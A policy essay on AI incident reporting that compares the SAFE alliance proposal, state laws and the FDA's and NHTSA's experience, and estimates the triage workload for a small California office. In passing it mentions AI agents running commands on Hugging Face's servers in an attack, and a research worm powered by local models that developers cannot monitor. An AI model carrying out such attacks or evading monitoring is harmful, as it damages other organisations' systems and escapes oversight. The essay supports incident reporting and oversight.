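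The first deadline is much shorter than California's 15 days. If OpenAI's July 5 discovery had counted as a reportable near miss, the report would have been due by about July 10, the day before its agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. But SAFE would have had to read the report and respond within a day to prevent the attack.

SAFE has no formal safe harbor, and governments could take part only as "non-controlling observers". Cybersecurity Dive reported in August that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic belonged to the alliance, so the incidents that prompted the proposal might have stayed outside the system. Some of the drafters sell security products and could benefit from the safeguards SAFE recommends.

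Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, argues in the CircleID article that SAFE lacks a public intermediary comparable to NASA. He would keep individual reports confidential but publish the lessons by default, with narrow and temporary exceptions. The company involved could correct errors but wouldn't decide alone whether publication was safe. This division is sensible, but there are so few frontier developers that readers may recognize the company even in a de-identified account.

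### Incidents beyond the largest developers

Laws that apply only to companies training the largest models don't cover many of the people who know about incidents. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) criticizes New York's RAISE Act for this reason. It describes a June experiment in which University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models, running on local computers, could power a worm that adapts as it spreads. Developers can't monitor models that others have downloaded, so they may never learn of such an attack.

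Matias and Zhang want the law to consider how independently an AI system acts, where people use it and what tools it controls, as well as the computing power used to train it. They also want reports from the whole supply chain, which could include cloud companies and businesses that use agents. Pesticide reporting, one of Wei and Heim's cases, already works somewhat like this. Farm workers, doctors, poison control centres, laboratories and state agencies all contribute reports, because no single group sees all the harm.

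A legal duty to report incidents would be hard to enforce on every business that uses an agent, as the FDA found with hospitals. Reporting was much better from hospitals in the FDA's MedSun network, which offered training and electronic forms. This gives some support to Matias and Zhang's proposal to make reporting easier. Regulators could reasonably require reports from developers and large cloud companies, and make voluntary reporting easy for everyone else.

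### Triage and staffing in a small office

Carnegie lists triage among the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. The growth in device reports at the FDA shows how quickly an office's original procedures can become inadequate.

Suppose Cal OES had five analysts working about 9,000 hours a year in total. Investigating 12 serious incidents, with three people on each for three weeks, would take about 4,300 hours. The remaining 4,700 hours would be enough for about 6,800 other reports at NHTSA's average of 41 minutes each. Matias and Zhang note that Meta's agent system quickly passed four million users. If one user in 500 sent in a report each year, that product alone would generate 8,000 reports.

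The office would therefore need to sort reports before reading them closely. The FDA's failures suggest some rules for doing this:

- One named person should read urgent reports on the day they arrive. The FDA often left them waiting even when it received only about one a week.
- The online form should reject reports without essential details, such as the date the company learned of the incident and the model version. It should accept "unknown" for details that take time to establish, so that it doesn't delay an urgent warning.
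- Analysts shouldn't rely on the company's own severity rating, since device makers often filed deaths under another label.
- Companies could combine repeated minor incidents into one report that states how many there were, but the first few of any kind should get individual reports.
- Someone should regularly read a random sample of the low-priority reports to check what the sorting misses.

Hiring may be as difficult as funding. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* says that AI expertise in California's government "barely exists", and that this discourages insiders from raising concerns. The think tank IFP wants Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at least $84 million a year. The centre's predecessor had $10 million in 2024, according to Gailmard and colleagues. The centre also evaluates models, so only part of any increase would pay for staff to read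 incident reports.
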